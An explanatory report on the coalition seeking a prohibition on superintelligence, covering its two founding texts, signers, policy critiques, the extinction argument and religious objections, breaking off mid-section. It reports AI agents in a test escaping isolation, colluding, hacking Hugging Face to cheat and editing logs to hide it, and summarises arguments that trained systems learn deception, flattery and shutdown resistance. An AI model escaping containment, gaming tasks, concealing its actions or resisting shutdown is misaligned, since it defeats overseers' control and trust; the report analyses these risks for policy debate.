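# Why different groups want superintelligence stopped, and whether they want the same policy

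## The demand and the people who signed it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, though many leading AI companies say they intend to. Since October 2025, a group of scientists, clergy, trade unionists, parents' advocates, conservatives and progressives has called for a prohibition on developing it. Some fear human extinction. Others fear mass unemployment, the loss of self-government, or the harm chatbots do to children, and some hold that building a replacement for human beings offends human dignity.

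In this report, "the coalition" means everyone who has signed either of two short texts, the Statement on Superintelligence of 22 October 2025 (the Statement) or the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 (the Declaration). The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, organised both. The coalition has no common programme beyond these texts. Their exact wording matters because people who sign the same sentence for different reasons may want different laws.

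### The Statement of October 2025

The signers' entire demand is a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted before scientists widely agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it.

In a short preamble above the demand in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the organisers acknowledge that AI tools may bring health and prosperity. They then list people's worries about superintelligence: economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; risks to national security; and, last, "potential human extinction". The list includes most of the coalition's motives, but not harm to children.

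The two conditions are independent, and both must be met before the prohibition can be lifted. It would stay if scientists agreed that a design was safe but most of the public still refused it, or if the public was eager but scientists had not yet agreed. Because the wording is only "not lifted before", someone could sign and still want to keep the prohibition after both conditions were met. The text doesn't specify who judges whether a consensus exists or how to measure buy-in.

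Signers have already read the sentence in different ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited AI scientist, spoke of how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", as if it were a goal. The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and thought that by definition nobody could control it. If he is right, scientists could never honestly reach the consensus that the Statement requires. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". All four comments appear in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, which is the Institute's launch release under a later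 date. Proof of safety would satisfy Russell and probably Bengio, but it seems unlikely to satisfy Moore.

In March 2023 the Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the major companies stopped. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of several AI companies signed it, but it committed them to no specific action. The Statement of 2025 asks for more than that sentence because it calls for a prohibition, but for less than the March 2023 letter because it covers only superintelligence. CBS News reported in *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* that Max Tegmark, the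 Institute's president and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the chief executives of the major American developers about the 2025 Statement but did not expect them to sign. He said he wanted to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government steps in.

More than 800 public figures had signed on the day of the launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's own pages give different current totals. In July 2026 the Statement's site showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while a page on the Institute's main site shows 134,015 beside the Statement's title. It is safe to say that tens of thousands of people have signed. The range of signers matters more than the number. The Center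 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

### The Declaration of March 2026

The Declaration took longer to prepare. Participants wrote the text in several workshops, according to Hardin (2026) in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, and the coalition then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Tegmark invited about 90 political, religious and community leaders to the meeting, at a Marriott hotel, and none of them knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, as Nguyen (2026) reported in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, for The Verge. Nguyen puts the meeting in early January 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) bears the dates 26 to 28 January. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation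 of Teachers, worked on the draft but could not attend the meeting.

The organisers deliberately left out the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had dominated earlier conferences through their size and money. The Institute had included the industry in 2017, when it gathered over 100 technologists at Asilomar in California to write 23 principles for beneficial AI. The endorsers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who now run some of the companies the Declaration is meant to restrain.

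Every position in the Declaration won the approval of at least 94% of those present. That is striking because they included both allies of Steve Bannon and the people who drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. But the Institute had picked the guests, the likeliest opponents were absent, and the vote was on statements that few people would oppose, such as the principle that AI must be "transparent, accountable, reliable".

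The published text lists 33 principles under five headings. Hardin's press account also gives 33, but Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* gives 34.

| Heading | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | an off-switch; no systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | no AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies |
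| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | no exploiting children's emotional attachment; testing of chatbots before release |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | no legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | developer liability; criminal penalties for some executives |

The Statement's demand reappears in the Declaration as one principle under "Keeping Humans in Charge", with two small changes. The Statement requires scientists to agree that development *will* be safe and controllable, which is a prediction about how particular companies will behave, while the Declaration requires them to agree only that it *can* be. The Declaration's prohibition also runs "until" the conditions hold, which suggests that it then ends, whereas the Statement only rules out ending it sooner. Nobody in the coalition seems to have treated these differences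 as important, but a lawyer drafting a statute would have to address them.

A signature on the Declaration is therefore weaker evidence of support for a ban than a signature on the Statement. The ban is one of 33 items, and the original text records only that signers "agree with the spirit" of the principles. A parents' group may have signed because of the principles about children and have no firm view about superintelligence. Some signers put reservations in writing, including the Project Liberty Institute, which noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy.

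### Who signed what

The names most often cited in each camp are these.

| Camp | The Statement | The Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell | Bengio, Russell |
| Conservatives | Steve Bannon, former Trump strategist; Glenn Beck, broadcaster | Bannon, Beck, Institute for Family Studies |
| Security officials | Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser | Rice |
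| Religious leaders and bodies | Paolo Benanti, papal adviser on AI; Johnnie Moore; Walter Kim, National Association of Evangelicals | Moore, Kim, Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
| Labour | none in the launch release | AFL-CIO Tech Institute, American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA |
| Progressive groups | none in the launch release | Progressive Democrats of America, Public Citizen |
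| Parents and child safety | Prince Harry and Meghan, as digital safety advocates | Parents RISE!, David's Legacy Foundation, Blessed Mother Family Foundation |
| Business | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple; Richard Branson, founder of Virgin | Branson; Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI |

The coalition grew in two steps. Scientists, evangelicals, conservative broadcasters and former officials were prominent from the start. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, whose publisher takes donations from the Institute, singled out Moore as a sign of concern on the religious right because he had been one of Donald Trump's earliest supporters. Unions and progressive organisations joined as institutions with the Declaration, whose other principles directly address their concerns. Labour support for the Declaration is narrower than early reports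 implied. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, did not sign, though its Tech Institute, a separate entity, did. The Verge corrected its story to reflect this.

Weingarten told Nguyen that her teachers' union might have pushed the issue of child safety on its own, but with limited pressure on lawmakers. Together with other unions, churches and some political opponents, she said, it could make lawmakers nervous. This is a reason to join a coalition, separate from any reason to stop superintelligence. A group that joins for leverage needs its allies to stay, but it doesn't have to share their fears.

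The site of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now lists 313 organisations, some of them twice, and more than 900 individuals. The organisations range from the teachers' union to a Christian school and a photographer's business. The most surprising individual is Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, because the declaration includes a principle against developing superintelligence and he leads a team with that word in its name. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that Microsoft began its own effort toward what Suleyman calls "Humanist Superintelligence" in November 2025, with him in charge.

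The two positions are compatible if Suleyman reads the demand as Russell does, as a safety requirement on a project that may go ahead. Suleyman said something close to this in an interview that The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* relayed in December 2026: "If we can't align it we should not build it." Aligning a system means making it reliably pursue the aims that people intend. But under his formula a developer could decide for itself whether it had succeeded, whereas the Statement and the Declaration would require scientists at large and the public to agree. An industry signature on the principle does little to show that the industry would let scientists and the public make that judgment.

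### Whether a sentence without a policy is any use

Some critics replied at once that the Statement could not be turned into an acceptable law. The best known is Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI earlier in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, reported Ball's exchange with several other signers in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

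According to Mowshowitz, Ball argues that a prohibition has to bind everyone, because if one country stops, another will build superintelligence as soon as it is technically possible. He says a body able to bind everyone would be a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which he thinks would be worse than the danger it would avert. On this view, the sentence feels good to sign only because it doesn't mention the institution that would carry it out. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

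Ball also objected to the conditions. He said he would have kept quiet if the text had simply been "we shouldn't do this ever". He was troubled by a prohibition that lasts until somebody has proved the technology safe, because he could not see how existing research would proceed in the meantime. This is a real problem, since scientists may need to study powerful systems to learn how to control them, and a broad ban could forbid building those systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed, was surprised by the objection because he had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

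Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended vague statements, arguing that people first establish that many of them care about something and make specific plans afterwards. He also disputed Ball's picture of what a prohibition would look like, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz makes the same case in terms of common knowledge, which a group has when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A senator or an engineer who privately opposes building superintelligence may stay silent for fear of being alone, and a public list of names removes that fear even if it contains no plan. The Institute says in the preamble that the Statement is meant to create common knowledge, and the Center for AI Safety gave the same purpose for its sentence in 2023.

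Tegmark compared the demand to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters, he argued, were right to call for a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that this affected the principle. The difference does seem to matter in one respect. A ban on child labour protects most factory children whether childhood ends at fourteen or sixteen, but the definition of superintelligence could determine whether a law stops nothing until it is too late or stops a large part of ordinary AI research.

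Mowshowitz also argues that any reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development over the next few years if the Statement's loudest critics, who do not expect superintelligence that soon, are right. The inference is sound, but it depends on the critics' forecast. Many signers expect superintelligence much sooner, and if they are right, the prohibition would have to restrict development immediately.

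The defenders have the stronger argument on the narrow question, because a short statement can show that opposition exists without being a bill. But Alexander assumes that the people who agreed on the statement will also agree on the plans that follow. Ball's objection applies to that later stage, as does an older debate in political and legal theory.

### Two accounts of agreement without shared reasons

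Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that judges on the same court often agree on who should win a case and on a modest reason for it, while disagreeing about the deep theory of law that would justify the result. Citizens can likewise agree on protecting endangered species even though some care about the species themselves and others about ecosystems or possible medicines. Such agreements work because the parties keep quiet about their foundational reasons, so nobody has to win the philosophical argument or lose it in public.

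Sunstein also described the reverse case, where people accept a general formula but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone favours freedom of speech, for example, but people disagree about how it applies in hard cases. The Statement has elements of both kinds of agreement. "Prohibit superintelligence" sounds like a particular outcome, as with the endangered species, but it is more like a general formula until somebody says which systems count.

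Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They were concerned about the split between researchers who worked on the present harms of AI, such as discrimination, and researchers who worked on long-term dangers from much more capable systems. They proposed that the two groups keep their separate outlooks but cooperate on selected policies that both had reason to want, which is a more modest aim than a common movement. The coalition against superintelligence is trying this kind of cooperation among groups that are much further apart.

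The American political philosopher John Rawls gave the other account, most fully in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same political conception of justice, each from within their own outlook. A Catholic and a secular liberal might both affirm freedom of conscience, the Catholic because faith cannot be forced and the liberal because people are autonomous. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. The difference shows when a group grows stronger. It will reopen the terms of a truce but keep to an overlapping consensus, because it believes the shared principles are right. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a just society, so his account applies to a single technology policy only by analogy.

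The two accounts lead to different expectations once somebody has to write the law. If the coalition is a Sunstein agreement, its members will stay united on the outcome they share, but their agreement won't help them settle further details, which they will have to negotiate one by one. For example, a union that signed to protect jobs and a scientist who signed to prevent extinction would have to bargain over how the law should treat a system that can do office work but could not escape human control. Alliances would probably shift from one clause to the next.

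If the coalition is an overlapping consensus, its members share a principle with enough content to settle at least some details. The best candidate is the Declaration's opening statement that AI should serve humanity and "not the reverse". Members would then appeal to that principle when arguing about a draft law, and would keep supporting the ban after their own demands had been met. Suppose a legislature passes strong protection for children who use chatbots, or gives unions a veto over automation. Whether a parents' group or a union kept campaigning against superintelligence afterwards would show whether it held the shared principle for its own sake or had only joined an alliance.

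### Four questions for a draft law

A draft law has to specify what it stops, when the ban ends, whether developers may publish model weights, and who enforces the rule. The Statement partly addresses when the ban ends and barely addresses the other three. Different motives could lead to different policies on these four points, so the comparison of motives focuses on them.

Even the Institute has used two definitions of superintelligence. The Statement's preamble defines it as AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and the launch release defines it as AI that can do so on "most". A system that beat every human at two thirds of these tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the release's definition. This report uses the preamble's definition, except where a legal text has its own. Since September 2026, the US administration has used "super intelligence",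 in two words, to mean AI in general, so an official document with that phrase in its title may have nothing to do with the systems that the coalition wants stopped.

Many signers also say they want more narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or field. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems such as today's chatbots fall between narrow AI and superintelligence, and the Statement does not cover them.

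The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is one attempt to put the demand into legal terms. Legislators who want a limit that an inspector can check often use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens in the training text (words and fragments of words), and then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A compute threshold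 measures a model's abilities only roughly, because better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

Bans differ in when they end. A prohibition can be permanent, or it can be conditional, which means it ends, or at least may end, once certain conditions are met. A pause is a temporary stop, usually until a government has rules or an agency in place. The prohibition in the coalition's texts is conditional, but a signer who thinks superintelligence is wrong in itself has no principled reason to want the conditions met.

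*May developers publish the weights?* A model is "open weight" if its developer releases its weights, or trained parameters, as Meta did with Llama 3.1. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Neither the Statement nor the Declaration mentions open weights. They might help to break AI monopolies, which the Declaration opposes, but the Declaration also requires an off-switch, and developers can't switch off copies that other people hold.

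The Declaration calls for independent oversight with authority to prohibit systems, criminal penalties for some executives, and safeguards against regulatory capture, which is control of a regulator by the companies it is supposed to restrain. It does not name an agency or treaty to enforce these measures, or say what should happen if a country outside the agreement continues development. Ball argues that enforcement poses a dilemma between a ban that binds too few and an authority that answers to nobody.

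## The argument from extinction and loss of control

Human extinction comes last in the Statement's list of worries, but the best-known scientists in the coalition rely on it most. Their argument has four premises.

1. Companies could build superintelligence soon.
2. Nobody knows how to give such a system reliable goals or keep it under control.
3. A superintelligence outside human control could kill everyone, or leave people alive but with no power over their own future.
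4. Humanity could not recover from either.
5. Therefore nobody, anywhere, may build superintelligence yet.

The conclusion also needs an assumption, often unstated, that the benefits of having superintelligence early do not justify the danger. The argument would no longer give a reason for a ban if somebody solved the problem in the second premise.

### Extinction by default, or too large a gamble

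Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, make the argument in its strongest form. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim that if anyone built superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone would die. Engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, not by writing the rules it follows, and nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers.

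Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sweetness that led them to invent sweeteners without calories. Training a system to be helpful, they argue, would likewise produce goals only loosely related to helpfulness, and a superintelligence would have the power to pursue them to extremes. It could wipe out humanity without hating anyone, because almost any large project takes matter and energy that people need to live. They don't claim to know how this would happen, just as a beginner playing a chess engine can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it.

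Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on machine learning, is much less certain. In September 2026 the BBC asked him about a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* reported that Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said that nobody knew how to make one. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported that he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He had previously put the risk at 10% to 20% over the coming decades. According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now expects it in perhaps ten or less.

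Hinton doesn't regard himself as a pessimist, and he thinks AI could still bring a wonderful future. But his case for caution needs only a moderate probability of catastrophe. In an interview described in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), he said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

Yoshua Bengio also treats extinction as a possibility rather than the expected result. He told the news agency AFP that AI might one day manage without humans in the physical world, and that "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity" (The Straits Times, *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*). He is confident that scientists can build AI that stays under control, and founded the nonprofit LawZero to do so. Canada and Germany gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars in September 2026.

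Both attitudes exist inside the AI companies. Several employees endorsed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (the Ban Act) when Sanders and Casar introduced it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (both quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Far more employees have backed a milder request. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

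The weaker version of the argument is hard to dismiss because uncertain premises can still imply a large risk. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a company builds superintelligence in the next few decades, a 50% chance that it escapes control if built, and a 50% chance that it then kills or permanently disempowers everyone. This person is unsure of each premise, but the chance of disaster is still 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15%, in the middle of Hinton's range. To bring the risk down to a level that most people would accept, a critic has to show that at least one premise is very unlikely, and critics have tried to do this for each of them.

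### Whether superintelligence is close

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn to predict text, and that text alone doesn't give them the working model of the physical world that even a cat has.

He has also offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1% and an answer of 500 tokens, that probability is less than 1%.

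The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but neither has to be true. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and a model can catch an early mistake in a later step. LeCun's point about the physical world doesn't depend on the formula. But even if he is right, the first premise is premature rather than false, because he expects machines to surpass people eventually by another route. The Statement would cover superintelligence of any design.

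Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, believes nearly the opposite. On 22 November 2026 he published an essay that began "Superintelligence is arriving." The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* set out his reasons. Wang thinks researchers have probably solved the scientific problems of making AI more capable, and that the remaining work is specialist knowledge, experimentation and "plumbing". He also expects AI to take over AI research and improve itself, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

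His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, which a mathematician at Anthropic said he had found with the company's Claude model two days earlier. The proof has passed several computer checks, and *Scientific American* reported that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid. If it holds up, it is strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. It is weaker evidence about management, diplomacy or experimental biology, where answers are harder to check. Wang also leads a laboratory with "superintelligence" in its name, so he has a professional interest in the belief that superintelligence is coming.

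Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, courts and factories adopt new tools slowly even when the tools work. They also doubt that "superintelligence" is a useful idea, because people already extend their abilities with technology and would have AI to help them too.

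Hospitals' slow adoption of AI may not matter much here, because the AI companies are the first users of their own products. If Wang is right about automated research, a system could improve a great deal inside one company before most of the economy had adopted the previous version. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that research also needs experiments, which take time. Evidence from the next few years should settle much of this factual disagreement.

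Another kind of sceptic thinks the subject is a distraction. Common Dreams reported that the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in response to Wang, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She thinks the danger comes from the people who control AI. Someone with that view could still want strict limits on AI companies, but not to prevent extinction or loss of control.

### Whether anyone could control it

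Wang accepts the second premise, at least for the most extreme systems. In an essay quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people controlling unconstrained self-improvement, or a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He also called his industry's assumption that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy". But Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. In a later post, Wang said that Meta had delayed one of its models for months to put safety first, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than for self-improvement.

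In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio explains how training can produce goals that nobody chose. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing. The people who wrote it had goals, so the model reproduces patterns of goal-directed behaviour. The developers then use reinforcement learning, letting the model try things and adjusting it so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Some rewards depend on whether human raters approve of an answer. A rater can mistake flattery for quality or fail to notice deception, so the training can reward pleasing or deceiving people as well as helping them.

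Bengio adds that staying in operation and gaining control would help a system achieve almost any other goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals. A system might therefore resist being shut down even if no one gave it the goal of surviving. When Bengio writes that a system "seeks" something, he means only that it behaves as if it did. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious.

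The most serious real case so far took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of 1,206 AI agents (programs that can take actions on their own). OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but *‘Oh my god!’* (Santos Paulo, 2026) reports that they found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages in a week. About 700 agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them cheat on their tasks. Agents then tried to edit their activity logs to hide what they had done.

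The attack is good evidence that a leading developer could not reliably control its own agents. The agents acted against instructions, got past the barriers between them and tried to conceal what they had done, all of which Bengio's account would predict. The attack is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the agents were trying to do well on a test, not to take over anything. OpenAI had set them hacking tasks, so they were more likely than most systems to hack something, and about 500 of them took no part in the attack. People also discovered what had happened. An optimist can argue that AI systems will misbehave clumsily, and get caught, long before they can misbehave skilfully, though a more capable system might have edited the logs without leaving a trace.

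OpenAI later paused some training of its most capable models while it added safeguards. The pauses show that a company can stop when it is worried enough, contrary to the common claim that competition leaves it no choice. But OpenAI may still not know how to solve the underlying problem, and it decides for itself when to resume.

Some researchers expect alignment research to keep up with the growth in AI capabilities. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that developers have advantages over an AI system that no parent or government has over a person, because developers can examine and change every number inside the system and test it as often as they like in invented situations. Others hope that AI systems will soon do much of the alignment research themselves.

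Access doesn't guarantee understanding, though, and human raters become less useful as the work becomes too hard for them to judge. Handing the research to AI means trusting the systems whose reliability is in question. The most telling reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. After Coxon's resignation, he wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems, NDTV Profit reported. He had strong professional reasons to say otherwise. His admission supports the second premise, which is only that nobody knows how to align such systems now, and the critics have little to counter him with on that point. It doesn't prove that nobody will find a method in time.

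In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that nobody should "deploy" superintelligence before they could reliably align and control it, according to Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*. This position is narrower than the Statement, which would prohibit development as well. A rule about public release would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test. If a system can do harm before anyone sells it, a law has to apply while the developer is still building it.

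### Whether the loss would be total and final

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the third premise. They argue that intelligence is not power and that society can deny an AI system power even if its goals are bad. Security engineers already do this with software they don't trust by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and keeping a way to shut it off. On this view, safety depends more on what people allow a system to do than on its goals.

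Hinton doubts that such limits would hold. He told the BBC that a superintelligence could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", and could design viruses or launch cyberattacks. The Hugging Face attack gives his view some support, because the isolation that failed is the kind of external control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They could fairly answer that one badly isolated test is a reason for better engineering. But that engineering would have to keep working against a system that is better at finding weaknesses than the engineers are.

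Extinction seems irreversible almost by definition. The main objection is that smaller disasters would come first and people would learn from them. Hinton himself expects this. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that he compared the Hugging Face attack to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He predicted an AI equivalent of Chernobyl by the end of 2027, perhaps a huge power cut or a week without a working financial system. He said humanity could recover from that, and that it might make people pay attention.

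Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from weaker systems may not apply to one strong enough to defeat its developers. A method can succeed on every weaker system, and nobody will know whether it works on the stronger one until that system exists. If it fails then, there is no second attempt. They put the most weight on this point, but it is also the hardest to test, because any experiment safe enough to run has to use a system that can't defeat its developers.

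Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disputes the numbers instead. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said of Hinton's 10% estimate (Geo News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*, 2026). He is right that no experiment produced the estimate, and Hinton says as much. But Huang's own claim that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 doesn't come from an experiment either. If nobody can calculate the risk, that is not a reason to treat it as zero.

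A stronger objection is that even if superintelligence is dangerous, avoiding the danger may not be worth the delay. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread these worries, argued in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, because everyone alive will die anyway and superintelligence might cure ageing. A simplified version of the calculation takes someone who has 40 years left but could expect to live another 1,000 if superintelligence went well. If *p* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises this person's life expectancy whenever (1 − *p*) × 1,000 is greater than 40, which is true if *p* is below 96%.

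The result depends heavily on the 1,000 years, which is a guess, and it leaves out future generations. A surgeon also needs the patient's consent, whereas a company that builds superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of eight billion people. Even under Bostrom's argument, waiting is worthwhile if it makes superintelligence much safer, and under many of his assumptions the best plan includes a short pause before full deployment. His paper is therefore a better argument against a permanent ban than against a conditional one.

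### Every developer, whoever profits

Unlike the other motives in the coalition, this one applies to every developer in every country. If the danger comes from the system, it doesn't matter whether the laboratory is in California or Shenzhen, or whether its owners mean well. Yoshua Bengio therefore asked governments, in his speech at the UN Security Council, to agree that "no one, no company and no country" should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm. He wants developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Yudkowsky went further in 2023, writing in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by air strike. His institute has since drafted an international agreement to halt development.

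A purely national ban would therefore satisfy this argument only in part, because everybody would still be in danger if another country went ahead. Opponents of a ban often say that the United States can't stop because China would build superintelligence first. On the extinction argument, a superintelligence that nobody controls wouldn't benefit China if China built it, or protect Americans if the United States did. Hinton finds this hopeful, because it gives governments that disagree about nearly everything else a shared interest in preventing AI from replacing human beings. But a government that rejects the second premise, and expects to control superintelligence, still has a reason to race.

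The argument also applies no matter who profits. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill for a public wealth fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. That might spread the gains more fairly, but it would not make an uncontrolled system any safer. Such a system would be no safer if a charity, a trade union or an elected government built it. Hinton blames greed for companies taking the risk, and he thinks some executives understand the dangers and prefer the money. But on this argument, companies would be wrong to take the risk even if they gave all the money away.

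People who make the extinction argument want the law to stop every developer in the world from building superintelligence, not just from releasing it, until someone can show that it would stay under human control.

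## The argument from human dignity and religious teaching

Even if somebody proved that a superintelligence would stay under human control, many religious members of the coalition and some secular ones might still object to building it, because they think it could wrong people without killing anybody. Their objection rests on an account of what a human being is, which theologians call an anthropology.

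### The image of God

The fullest Catholic account of human dignity written with AI in mind is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note published by the Vatican's offices for doctrine and for culture while Francis was pope. It starts from the line in Genesis that God created human beings in his own image. The Vatican considers intelligence part of that image and uses the word to cover loving, choosing and desiring as well as reasoning. It holds that a person's worth comes from the image itself and not from any skill, so an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person have as much worth as anyone else.

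Catholics also hold that body and soul form a single nature, and that people learn much of what they understand through the body, for example from an illness or an embrace after a quarrel. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. Many philosophers would dispute that. No test of performance could settle the disagreement, because the Vatican would say that a machine that produced every output of a human mind was still only imitating one.

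According to the same account, God made people for communion with him and with one another, and he told the first humans to till and keep the earth, so relationships and work are both part of the human calling. The Church counts science and engineering as forms of that work.

This view of the human person does not by itself imply a ban on superintelligence. The Vatican regards AI as a product of human intelligence that people can use for good or ill. It describes superintelligence as hypothetical, and says that some fear it could "eclipse the human person" while others welcome it.

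### Leo XIV's encyclical

Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a papal letter that sets out Church teaching. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") on 15 May 2026. According to the Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he chose that date, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to the condition of industrial workers.

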